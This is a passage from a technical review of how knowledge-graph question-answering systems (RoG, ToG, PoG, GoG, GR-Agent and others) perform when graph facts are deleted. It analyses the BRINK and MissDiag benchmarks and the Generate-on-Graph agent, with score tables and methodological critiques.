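HHR leaves out the questions that a system got wrong, so a system that finds fewer hard answers can score higher. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and finds 24 hard answers has an HHR of 0.30. One that answers 20 correctly and finds 10 hard answers has an HHR of 0.50, though it recovered fewer than half as many missing facts. Hits@Hard would be better for ranking systems, and HHR is more useful for comparing one system's results on the two versions of a graph.

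### How the systems did

Zhou and colleagues tested RoG, GNN-RAG, G-Retriever, PoG, ToG and StructGPT. Most scored clearly lower on both Hits@Any and F1 when the graph was incomplete. HHR fell for every system on every graph, even on Family, where the relations are simple and a language model should know how they combine. RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained on BRINK questions, lost less HHR than PoG and ToG, which were not.

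The paper shows these results in charts, but its appendix gives exact figures for RoG and PoG under the lenient scoring of earlier papers. The appendix doesn't name the graph these figures come from. RoG's hits fell from 69.5 to 63.0 and its F1 from 44.0 to 33.2. PoG's hits fell from 57.6 to 45.3 and its F1 from 30.2 to 18.6. RoG lost about 9% of its hits and 24% of its F1, while PoG lost 21% and 39%. Both systems still do worse under lenient scoring, but the drop looks much smaller in hits than in F1.

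G-Retriever performed about equally badly on the complete and incomplete graphs. It searches by text similarity, which tends to retrieve the topic and answer entities whether or not a triple connects them, along with a lot of irrelevant material. Its score on the complete graph was also too low to fall much, so its stability isn't evidence that it reasons well.

The appendix also has strict scores for GoG, the system from Xu and colleagues that fills gaps from the language model's memory. In this table, Hits@Hard is the product of the two columns before it.

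| Graph | Hits@Any | HHR | Hits@Hard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Family, incomplete | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| FB15k-237, complete | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

On Family, GoG's Hits@Any hardly changed between the complete and incomplete graphs, and with 198 test questions the difference is well within the margin of error. But GoG found the hard answer for 58% of questions on the complete graph and only 16% on the incomplete one. Its Hits@Any stayed steady because it still found other correct answers. On FB15k-237, it recovered about one in twenty missing facts.

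In about 70% of the systems' failures, the search never found a path that supported the answer. For instance, one question asked for the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The graph linked the city to Manhattan, and Manhattan to the United States Department of Housing and Urban Development. The search missed both links and returned a path through "Phone Number" to Pace University, and the model gave Pace University as its answer. In the other 30%, the search found a supporting path but the model still answered wrongly.

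### Why training helped

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs helps a system generalise to indirect paths. Another explanation is that RoG may be repeating paths it saw in training. They split the questions at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so questions built from the same rule can appear in both the training and test sets. RoG trains on the shortest path to the answer, and when the direct triple is gone, that path will often be the one the rule uses to infer the missing triple. After training on enough questions about brothers, RoG needs only to repeat "parent, then child" to answer a new one.

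Some test questions may be about the same fact as a training question. Family has 2,165 questions but only 1,830 missing triples, and Wikidata5m also has more questions than missing triples, so some triples must have produced more than one question. A random split can put one question about a triple in the training set and another in the test set.

Setting aside whole rules for the test would show whether training teaches a system to look for indirect evidence in general. One hint that it may not is that PoG did better than RoG on symmetric relations such as "sibling", where the system only has to read a surviving triple in reverse. Zhou and colleagues think that RoG may have overfitted to the patterns in its training questions. RoG used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, while PoG, ToG and StructGPT used GPT-3.5. RoG had the smaller drop in HHR despite using the smaller model, so its training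 is a likelier explanation than a stronger language model.

### Replacing names with numbers

BRINK keeps models from answering from memory by replacing each entity's name with a random number, so Barack Obama might become 39. The relations keep their readable names. A model can't have learned in training who the brothers of person 139 are, so a correct answer has to come from the graph or from a lucky guess among the numbers the model retrieves. BRINK therefore gives a cleaner measure of what the graph contributes than comparisons with a no-graph score, which depend heavily on prompts and scoring.

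To test how much names matter, Zhou and colleagues ran the systems on FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m with random numbers, official Freebase-style codes (such as /m/02mjmr for Obama) or ordinary names as labels. The systems did almost no better with codes than with random numbers, so if the language models had memorised which code belongs to whom, they couldn't use that knowledge. Names raised F1 considerably on both the complete and the incomplete graphs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems depend heavily on what their language models have memorised.

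Memory is probably part of the reason, but names also make a graph easier to understand. Someone who has never heard of Jazmyn Bieber can guess that she isn't a brother, and "United States Dollar" is recognisably a currency. ToG has to choose which entities to follow, and when they are labelled only with numbers, it can use only the relations that lead to them. The gain on complete graphs also fits this explanation, since those graphs contain the needed fact and a system doesn't have to remember it.

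One of the paper's examples of bad reasoning may be partly a labelling problem. A system retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton as Ian Holm's spouse, but answered "Marriage", an entity it had reached through facts about other actors' marriages. If the model was given only numbers in place of names, as in the default set-up, the labels didn't show which entity was a person. Replacing each real name with an invented one of the same kind, such as a made-up currency name for a currency, would prevent the model from answering from memory while keeping the graph readable.

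### How well the remaining evidence supports the missing fact

Every deleted fact was in the original graph, so the reference answers are as reliable as Freebase or Wikidata. It is less certain whether a careful reasoner should infer them from the facts that remain. Zhou and colleagues tried confidence and head-coverage thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6 and chose 0.3. Lower values let in unreliable rules, and higher values concentrated the questions on a few relations.

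Some of the inferences in the published examples are loose. In the Family dataset, the system should infer that persons 139 and 205 are brothers because 139 is the father of person 14 and 205 is the uncle of person 14, but 205 could just as well be the mother's brother. In Wikidata5m, it should infer that the Lumia 610 phone belongs to the "Nokia Rise" series because a phone linked to it by "follows" does. In FB15k-237, it should infer that the budget of *Annie Hall* is in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is recorded in dollars, though guessing "dollars" for every American film would work equally well.

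As a check, Zhou and colleagues gave two language models the surviving path for each question and the rule that connects that path to the answer. The table shows the share of questions for which each model named the right entity.

| Model | Family | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The models could therefore answer most questions when given the right material, so BRINK largely meets the objection to random deletion. Judging by these scores, a GPT-3.5 system can reach at most about 84% to 88%, even with a perfect search.

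But the check is easier than the real task. A model that receives the rule about parents and children and the path from Justin through Jeremy to Jaxon only has to read off the last name. It doesn't have to find the rule, decide whether to trust it, or choose between Jaxon and Jazmyn. A system that followed the rule on its own and listed all three candidates would get the hard answer, but its precision would be 1/3 and, if Jaxon is the only correct answer, its F1 would be 0.5. Some of BRINK's low F1 scores may therefore be due to weak rules rather than poor reasoning. Giving the models every path that fits the rule, including those with wrong endings, would show how often the evidence singles out the answer.

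Other questions are too easy because a remaining triple directly states the answer. In the Ian Holm example, the deleted triple is (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm), which can be inferred from (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton) because the spouse relation is symmetric. But the question is "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?", and the remaining triple already gives the answer. This can happen because the builders pick the question's topic entity at random from the two entities in the deleted triple.

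More generally, three kinds of rule leave a direct link between the same two entities: symmetric rules, inverse rules (a parent link implies a child link the other way) and hierarchical rules (one relation implies a broader one). Together they make up about 14% of the rules for FB15k-237 and 29% of those for Wikidata5m. Xu and colleagues deliberately deleted such links, so BRINK is a much easier test than theirs on these questions.

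### GR-Agent

If most failures come from the search, a better search should recover more of the missing facts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-Agent*, describe an agent that works this way. It uses an untrained language model, GPT-4o-mini, and three tools:

1. Path exploration takes an entity and a hop limit and returns every sequence of relations that starts there, such as "hasParent, hasSon", without naming the entities along the way.
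2. Path grounding takes the sequences that the model has selected and fills in the actual entities.
3. Answer synthesis picks the most relevant of the resulting chains and answers from them.

The agent keeps a memory of the relation sequences, the filled-in chains and the entities it has found so far. If the evidence seems insufficient, it can raise the hop limit or start again from another entity.

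For the question about Justin Bieber's brother, exploring up to two hops returns five relation sequences, including "hasParent, hasSon" and "hasParent, hasSpouse". Grounding turns these into chains through Jeremy to Jaxon and to Jeremy's wife, Erin Wagner. Another chain runs through Jazmyn and "hasSibling" to Jaxon. The model then chooses Jaxon. With "hasSon" in place of "hasChild", Jazmyn is no longer a candidate.

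Like RoG, GR-Agent plans in relations before it looks at entities. RoG has to learn in training which sequences of relations are likely, whereas GR-Agent lists those that exist around the entity and lets the model choose. Unlike ToG, it doesn't discard paths after each hop, so the list can be long. If every entity had 20 different relations, there could be up to 8,000 three-hop sequences. Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on Family and FB15k-237 but not on Wikidata5m, so its behaviour on a graph of realistic size is still unknown.

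On both graphs, GR-Agent outperformed the other untrained systems, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its performance dropped less when the triples were missing. On FB15k-237, it balanced Hits@Any and F1 better overall than the trained systems RoG and GNN-RAG, though RoG was better at recovering facts that follow from a chain of two relations.

For symmetric rules on FB15k-237, GR-Agent's HHR was 63.6%, compared with 50.0% for PoG. That comparison can involve only a few questions. Symmetric rules are 27 of the 1,066, so if questions were spread evenly over the rules, about 14 of the 540 test questions would involve one. A rate of 63.6% is consistent with 7 out of 11. For hierarchical rules, GR-Agent's HHR was 43.5%, so even there it missed the hard answer in more than half of the questions it got right.

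The prompts may explain some of the improvement. GR-Agent's instructions tell the model that real graphs are always incomplete, that it shouldn't expect a direct triple, and that it should try reversing and chaining relations. These hints describe how BRINK's questions work. The other systems ran with their original prompts, which were written for complete graphs. Adding the same hints to ToG and PoG would show how much the new tools contribute.

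One case from the paper suggests that a hint about reversing relations could help a lot. The question is which country Calvados, a French department, belongs to, and another system answered "Spain". Zhou and colleagues describe the solution as a three-hop path from Calvados to its capital, Caen, back to Calvados, and then to France, which contains it. The first two hops only lead back to Calvados, so the single triple (France, contains, Calvados) is enough to answer the question if the system reads it backwards.

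## The MissDiag experiments on which missing facts do the damage

BRINK removes only facts that other facts imply. In practice any fact can be missing, and losing one about the answer may do more harm than losing one about the entity in the question. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) compared such losses. It kept each question, its correct answers and the system the same, and changed only the edges of the small graph supplied with the question.

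### The questions and their graphs

The questions come from KGQAGen-10k, a dataset that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. They built it because they found the older datasets unreliable. In samples they checked by hand, they judged only 52% of the WebQSP questions and 49% of the CWQ questions factually correct. For the WebQSP question of who is president of Peru now, the reference answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

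For the new set, GPT-4.1 explored small parts of Wikidata, wrote questions that need at least two facts, and listed the triples that support each answer. Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if a query on Wikidata returned its answer. In a manual check of 300 questions, 96% were correct.

Wang and colleagues used the 1,079 questions in the development portion. They turned the evidence for each question into a "support graph", to which they could add "context edges" around the topic entities. Every system worked only with this graph, so even the agents had very little to search.

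### Four ways to remove edges

The severity α sets the share of a graph's edges to delete. It differs from the deletion rate in the earlier experiments, which gave each triple on the correct path its own chance of being deleted. For a graph with n edges, where n is at least two, the removal budget is

k = min(n − 1, max(1, round(αn)))

At least one edge goes and at least one stays. Wang and colleagues then choose the edges in four ways:

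- Random removal shuffles all the edges.
- Removal near the topic entity ("source-context") takes edges that touch a topic entity but not an answer.
- Removal by relation type ("relation-level") groups the edges by relation and starts with the most common one.
- Removal near the answer ("answer-adjacent") takes edges that touch an answer first, then edges one step further out.

Each method deletes the first k edges on its list, or all of them if the list has fewer than k. The loss for a question is its F1 with the complete graph minus its F1 after removal, so a negative loss means the score rose. Wang and colleagues average the loss over all questions.

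### One graph by hand

A worked example in the instructions for GPT-4.1 asks for the astronomical journal that followed *Zeitschrift für Astrophysik*, and adds that its publisher is EDP Sciences and its editor Thierry Forveille. Three triples support the answer, *Astronomy and Astrophysics*:

1. (Astronomy and Astrophysics, publisher, EDP Sciences)
2. (Astronomy and Astrophysics, editor, Thierry Forveille)
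3. (Zeitschrift für Astrophysik, followed by, Astronomy and Astrophysics)

Suppose the graph also contains three context edges, made up here for illustration:

4. (EDP Sciences, country, France)
5. (Thierry Forveille, occupation, astronomer)
6. (Zeitschrift für Astrophysik, country, Germany)

At 30% severity, the budget is two of the six edges (0.3 × 6 = 1.8, rounded to 2). Random removal can pick any of 15 pairs, and only three leave all the supporting triples in place. Removal near the topic entities deletes two of edges 4, 5 and 6, none of which the question needs. Removal by relation type deletes edges 4 and 6, because "country" is the only relation that occurs twice.

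Removing triples near the answer deletes two of the three supporting triples. The third still contains *Astronomy and Astrophysics*, the only journal in the graph that the question doesn't name. A model could still give the right answer, even though the graph no longer shows that the journal meets all three conditions.

### Losses across thirteen systems

Wang and colleagues tested three models trained to pick answers from a graph (ReaRev, NuTrea and NSM), three prompting methods (MindMap, StructGPT and KG-GPT) and three agents (ToG, PoG and GoG). The prompting methods and agents all used Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested four language models that answered directly, with the triples in the prompt. The table shows the F1 points lost at 30% severity on the 1,050 questions for which all four kinds of removal were possible.

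| System | Complete graph | Near answer | Random | By relation | Near topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | 12.2 | 1.9 | −2.7 | −9.9 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 12.1 | 3.0 | −5.2 | −24.1 |
| MindMap | 46.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 | −0.7 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
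| PoG | 79.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 85.3 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct | 90.0 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 84.4 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 81.2 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Removing facts near the answer lowered every system's score the most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing facts near the topic entity made little difference to most systems. If it changed the result on about one question in ten, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus two points, and about half of the losses would be indistinguishable from zero. But NuTrea and NSM improved by far more than the margin of error.

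GoG, which has the language model write facts that the graph lacks, lost 19.8 points when facts near the answer were missing, compared with 11.4 for ToG and 11.6 for PoG. Its final score was also the lowest, at 61.9 against about 68 for the other two. The comparison is fair, since all three agents used the same backbone and the same damaged graphs. However, GoG did far better than ToG on CWQ in the tests by Kang and colleagues, where the two also shared a backbone but had to search a large graph. MissDiag's support graphs have only a few edges, so ToG has little chance of following a wrong path. The questions may also put GoG at a disadvantage, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to avoid any that general knowledge could answer, and a small model will often have to guess the missing fact.

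### Severity, answers and graph size

Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 10%, 30% and 50% severity with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing facts near the answer did the most damage at each level, and its effect grew fastest as severity increased. Removing facts near the topic entity had a small effect that barely changed. The steps between levels are uneven, though. In a graph with two to four edges, 10% and 30% severity both delete one edge, which is half the evidence in a two-edge graph.

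The next table averages the four direct models at 30% severity.

| Questions | Complete graph | Loss, random | Loss, near answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90.8 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Several answers | 54.5 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| Small graph | 80.5 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Medium graph | 87.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Large graph | 89.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

When edges near the answer were deleted, questions with several answers lost about twice as many F1 points as questions with one. Having several answers protected a question's Hits@1 score, but F1 also falls when a system misses some of the answers. If a question has four answers that each depend on a different edge, deleting one edge limits recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.86, while Hits@1 can stay at 1.

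Large graphs lost much less than small ones, even though the budget grows with the graph. Answers in large graphs probably have more edges, so some of those edges are likely to remain. In small graphs, rounding adds to the damage, as in the two-edge case.

The scoring rule made little difference. Exact matching can reject a correct answer for its wording, such as "Australian dollar" when the answer listed in WebQSP is "AUD". Wang and colleagues rescored the direct models with a rule that accepts answers with the same meaning. No loss changed by more than about a point, and removing facts near the answer still did the most damage.

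### What topic-side removal deletes

The number of eligible edges limits how many each method can delete. In a ten-edge graph with only one eligible edge near the topic entity, random removal deletes three edges and topic-side removal deletes one. Some of the small losses in the topic-side column may therefore come from deleting fewer edges. This would also help explain why the effect hardly grew with severity, since raising the budget changes nothing once all the eligible edges are gone.

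The same limit applies to removal near the answer, but there it strengthens the result. Random removal always uses its whole budget, so removal near the answer never deletes more edges than random removal, yet it did more damage to all thirteen systems. That conclusion holds, but it partly follows from the method, because removal near the answer starts with the triples that mention the answer, and a system that reads its answers from the graph can't return an entity that no longer appears there.

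The edges near the topic entity may not have been evidence. In the journal example, all three supporting triples touch the answer, so without context edges nothing would be eligible for topic-side removal. The same is true of the other complete question in the instructions for GPT-4.1, which has two supporting triples. Yet 1,050 of the 1,079 development questions had eligible edges. If the two examples are typical, most of the graphs must have contained context edges around the topic entities, and topic-side removal mainly deleted those.

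The small losses therefore don't show that a system doesn't need the first step of a path. In the question about Apple's time zone, (Apple, headquarters, Cupertino) touches the topic entity but not the answer, so it is eligible for topic-side removal, and deleting it breaks the path. Whether the method deletes it may depend on a tie-breaking rule. The method sorts eligible edges by the distance of their farther end from the nearest topic entity, which is one step for every edge except those joining two topic entities. The edges linking Apple to its headquarters and to its founders would tie.

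Other experiments suggest that whether a fault is on the path matters more than whether it is near one end of it. Zhou and colleagues found that breaking one path hurt RoG more than deleting a fifth of all triples at random. In *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), faults within two hops of the question's entities generally hurt existing systems more than faults spread over the whole graph, because more of them fell on the paths the systems needed.

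Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, separated the effect of the path to the answer from that of the surrounding triples more cleanly. The study used 125 Wikidata questions with 50 triples each. One test kept the path and replaced all the other triples, about half of the total, with facts from an unrelated question. Across four models, F1 changed by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +3.1). Another test replaced all the triples, including the path. The average F1 of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then fell from 62.7 to 23.1, even though the models could use their own knowledge.

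A small drop in score is also weak evidence of good reasoning, because the system may never have used the missing facts. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered graphs until their structure and meaning were very different, and the older systems they tested performed about as well as before.

### When removing facts helps

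NSM's score rose from 46.7 to 70.8 after topic-side removal. Having few edges eligible for removal can't explain this increase, because removing fewer edges can only make a loss smaller.

The way NSM works offers a possible reason. As He, Lan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals*, the model starts from the topic entities and spreads probability along the edges. At each step it focuses on part of the question and compares that part with every relation. An entity e then receives a signal from its neighbours e′:

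signal(e) = Σ p(e′) · match(question, r)

The sum runs over the edges r that link e to its neighbours, and p(e′) is the probability that neighbour e′ had after the previous step. In the journal example, EDP Sciences passes a signal to *Astronomy and Astrophysics*. It also passes one to France, unless the model has learned that "country" is irrelevant here. NSM describes entities only by their relations, so it can't tell from the name that France isn't a journal, and deleting the edge to France removes a competing candidate answer.

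Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They trained NSM on complete graphs, so it could have learned to ignore any context edges, but its low starting score suggests it didn't learn this well. If those edges were the problem, much of the gain came from removing distractions the experimenters had added. Running NSM on the supporting triples alone would show how much of the gain came from this.

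Language models that read the triples in a prompt seem to gain little from this kind of pruning. In MissDiag, the direct models' scores changed by between −3.0 and +0.5 points after topic-side removal. Canedo tested two kinds of prompt on the same 77 questions, and F1 was 75.2 when the prompt contained only the path and 73.0 when it was padded to 50 triples, a difference within the margin of error.

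Pruning can help when the graph is faulty. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed about 40% of the entities and relations from graphs that language models had extracted from documents. They merged duplicates, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models", and filtered out triples that looked wrong. Four question-answering systems improved as a result. Merging duplicates keeps the facts, so this doesn't show that missing knowledge helps.

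Some tasks also depend less on any single fact. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) had models propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research, each with a graph of 15 to 18 triples. Subsets of up to eight triples often led to proposals close to those from the full graph, and even random subsets recovered much of its effect. Unlike an answer to a question about one journal, an open-ended proposal can start from many different facts.

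### Compared with no graph at all

MissDiag always leaves at least one edge in the graph, so it never tests models without a graph. Even the models labelled "direct" read the surviving triples in their prompts. Their high scores, up to 90.0 with the complete graph, show that small models can answer well when given the evidence, but not how much they can answer from what they learned in training.

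Zhang and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They ran Llama-3.1-8B without a graph on the test portion of the same question set, and it scored 9.0. In MissDiag, the same model scored 68.6 after facts near the answer were removed. The questions and prompts differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 60 points. So even an incomplete support graph was far better than none for this model, in contrast to the results for ToG on CWQ and WebQSP. The model could answer few of the questions without a graph, and much of the evidence was still in its prompt. Stronger models have less to gain, as GPT-4.1 scored 48.0 without a graph.

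A proper no-graph test would also need to keep the instructions the same. Canedo found that models given no facts scored 29.9 when they could use their own knowledge, but 3.5 when told to answer only from the facts provided. The stricter instruction would make almost any damaged graph look better than no graph.

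## Generate-on-Graph, which lets the model write the missing facts

Alongside their deletion tests in 2024, Xu and colleagues built Generate-on-Graph (GoG), an agent that tries to fill gaps in the graph. When its search finds no triple that answers the question, the language model writes one from what it learned in training and uses it as if it came from the graph.

### The loop on the Cupertino question

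GoG uses ReAct, a way of prompting in which a model writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The prompt offers three actions (search an entity, generate triples, or finish with an answer) and includes three worked examples. With Cupertino's time zone deleted, the question about Apple's headquarters goes as follows:

1. The model decides to locate the headquarters first and searches Apple. A fixed query fetches Apple's relations: "founder", "headquarter" and "CEO". The model picks "headquarter", which adds (Apple, headquarter, Cupertino) to its notes.
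2. It searches Cupertino and gets two triples, one placing the town in California and one listing Palo Alto as a neighbour.
3. Neither gives a time zone, so the model chooses to generate. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, picks the most relevant triples from those already seen.
4. The model writes new triples, using the selected ones and its memory. GoG repeats this step several times, because the output varies. In the published example, one attempt gives Pacific Standard Time for Cupertino, another gives it for both California and Cupertino, and a third gives Eastern Standard Time for Cupertino.
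5. The same model reads all the candidates and keeps (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time).
6. It finishes with Pacific Standard Time.

When the model writes an entity that the search has not yet reached, GoG has to find that entity's identifier in Freebase. BM25 retrieves entities with similar names, and the model chooses among them by type, which would separate Georgia the country from Georgia the state. This lets GoG get past a gap in the middle of a path. If the headquarters triple were missing instead, the model could write "Cupertino", link it to the graph and look up its time zone.

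The model may also answer "unknown", in which case GoG goes back to the last entity it searched and fetches neighbours one hop further out. From Cupertino, this would bring in California's triples, including its time zone if the graph records one. GoG takes this extra step only after an "unknown", so if the model generates an answer straight away, GoG doesn't check whether the graph had the evidence one hop further out.

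### Scores as more facts disappear

These are GoG's Hits@1 scores with GPT-3.5 and its lead over ToG in points. The paper used the June 2023 version of the model, so the scores are of historical interest.

| Crucial triples deleted | GoG, CWQ | Lead over ToG | GoG, WebQSP | Lead over ToG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 8.5 | 78.7 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 44.9 | 4.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 6.4 | 66.6 | 5.2 |
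| 60% | 36.2 | 2.5 | 62.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 34.4 | 3.0 | 56.5 | 0.6 |
| No graph | 38.8 | – | 62.6 | – |

GoG beat ToG at every deletion rate. If it won mainly by writing missing facts, its lead should grow as more facts are deleted. On CWQ, however, the lead was largest with the complete graph. On WebQSP, it peaked at 5.2 points at 40% deletion, but falls to 3.2 with the other ToG score that the paper reports for the same setting. Most of the WebQSP leads are also too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 questions.

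GoG did tolerate more deletion than ToG before it became worse than having no graph. By the same straight-line estimate as before, its advantage over using no graph disappears at about 54% deletion on CWQ, compared with 33% for ToG. On WebQSP, it disappears at 60%. Xu and colleagues list among GoG's limitations that a plain step-by-step prompt does better when the graph is very incomplete.

This is a strange weakness in a system that can fall back on the model's memory whenever it likes. The paper's figures on how often GoG generated triples, and how often it then answered correctly, suggest a reason. If the first figure is a share of questions, the accuracy x on the remaining questions follows from

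overall score = g · h + (1 − g) · x

where g is the share of questions with generation and h is the accuracy on them. For GPT-3.5 on CWQ:

| Crucial triples deleted | Questions with generation | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on the rest (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 53.8% | 56% |
| 20% | 33.8% | 45.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 35.9% | 52.9% | 39% |
| 60% | 39.1% | 45.2% | 30% |
| 80% | 39.8% | 48.7% | 25% |

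When GoG generated triples, it answered about half the questions correctly, however incomplete the graph was. Its accuracy on the other questions fell by more than half as the graph lost facts. WebQSP shows the same pattern. Accuracy was 63% to 66% at the two extremes of graph completeness when GoG generated triples, but fell from about 82% to 50% when it didn't. At 80% deletion, only about a tenth of CWQ's correct paths were intact, yet the model generated triples for just 40% of the questions. On many of the others, it presumably gave up or answered from whatever the search had found.

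GoG may have generated facts mainly when the model knew the answer. If so, generating on every question would not raise accuracy to 49% on the questions where it did not generate. But there was some room for improvement on those questions. If GPT-3.5 alone had matched GoG on the questions where GoG generated, it would have needed to get about 32% of the rest right to reach its overall score of 38.8, and GoG got only 25% of them right. The model seems to have been worse at detecting that it needed to generate facts than at generating them.

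### Skill as a searcher and skill as a source

Xu and colleagues also ran GoG with three other backbones: Qwen1.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4.

| Backbone | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted | CWQ, no graph | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted | WebQSP, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 78.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 63.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 77.9 | 70.2 | 65.1 |
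| Llama-3-70B | 59.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 75.7 |

Without a graph, GPT-4 and Llama-3 scored about the same on CWQ, at 55.6 and 54.0. With the complete graph, GPT-4 was 15.6 points ahead. It must therefore have been better at using the graph, which involves splitting up the question, choosing relations and recognising answers. Llama-3 gained only 5.6 points from the complete graph, compared with 16.3 for Qwen.

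At 40% deletion, Llama-3 lost 5 points on CWQ and GPT-4 lost almost 15. Llama-3 had gained little from the graph, so its smaller drop isn't evidence that it is more robust. GPT-4 still scored higher on the damaged graph.

Using Generate-on-Graph, all four models scored higher with the damaged graph than with no graph on both question sets, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. Few of these differences would mean much alone, but all eight are gains. This is an improvement on ToG, whose scores with GPT-3.5 fell to about the no-graph level or below.

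It is less clear whether GoG makes full use of the model's memory. We estimated earlier that 43% of CWQ paths survive 40% deletion. If GoG answers the questions whose paths survive as well as it does with the complete graph, its accuracy on the rest would be about 36% for GPT-3.5, 39% for Qwen, 51% for Llama-3 and 49% for GPT-4. Each figure is 3 to 8 points below the same model's score on all questions without a graph. Broken paths tend to be longer, and questions that need longer paths are probably harder, which may explain some or all of that gap. The same estimate for ToG with GPT-3.5 was 31%, so GoG appears to recover some of the answers that ToG's search loses, though perhaps not all.

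More recently, *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared both agents over five runs each on GPT-5.2 at 40% deletion. GoG did clearly better on WebQSP, averaging 78.1 to ToG's 70.2. On CWQ, GoG averaged 61.4 and ToG 59.2, but scores varied by more than two points from run to run, so GoG may have no advantage there. The paper gives no score for GPT-5.2 without a graph, so it is unclear whether either agent did better than the model answering from memory.

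### How much comes from generation

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Xu and colleagues removed the generate action and kept the rest of GoG.

| Questions and graph | Without generation | With generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, complete | 62.7 | 63.3 | 0.6 |
| CWQ, 40% deleted | 48.6 | 50.6 | 2.0 |
| WebQSP, complete | 74.7 | 77.9 | 3.2 |
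| WebQSP, 40% deleted | 69.4 | 71.1 | 1.7 |

On CWQ at 40% deletion, GoG with GPT-3.5 scored 6.4 points higher than ToG. Generation added two points in the ablation, so roughly two thirds of the lead would come from better searching. This split is approximate because the ablation appears to use Qwen, judging by its complete-graph scores, and the paper doesn't test ToG with Qwen.

Even the two-point gain from generation is uncertain. On CWQ at 40% deletion, Qwen scores 49.2 in the table of backbones but 50.6 in the ablation. With the lower score, the gain falls to 0.6 points. The WebQSP scores also differ, at 70.2 and 71.1. The paper doesn't explain the differences. They could come from separate runs, since the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, was 0.7.

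GoG searches better because it follows Freebase's unnamed nodes, which ToG tends to ignore because they have no readable name. Freebase uses these nodes to record many events, each linking a person, a date, a place and so on. One question asks where the "Country Nation World Tour" artist went to college. Both agents identified the artist as Brad Paisley, whose education is recorded through three unnamed nodes. ToG retrieved someone else's bachelor's degree and answered the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. GoG searched all three nodes and found Belmont University. No triples were missing for this question, and GoG generated none.

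On WebQSP, generation helped more with the complete graph than with the damaged one, so it must partly be compensating for poor searches. For example, when asked which Canadian province was the location for the television show *The Lottery*, GoG found that the show was filmed in Montreal, but then picked the wrong relations and retrieved a list of the city's tourist attractions. The model correctly generated "Quebec" from memory, although the graph also contained the province.

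With GPT-4, the evidence that generation explains GoG's lead over ToG is stronger on WebQSP than on CWQ. On WebQSP, GoG led by about 4 points with the complete graph and by 8.5 at 40% deletion. On CWQ, its lead was about 4 points in both cases. Many WebQSP questions need just one fact, so one good guess is enough to answer them. A CWQ question may have several gaps, and the model has to notice and fill each one correctly.

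### Related triples as hints

Xu and colleagues varied how many related triples the model saw while generating. A few relevant ones raised accuracy considerably. In most cases, adding more eventually lowered it, because the later triples had little to do with the question. The researchers suggest that the relevant triples may help the model recall a fact it already knows or infer a new one.

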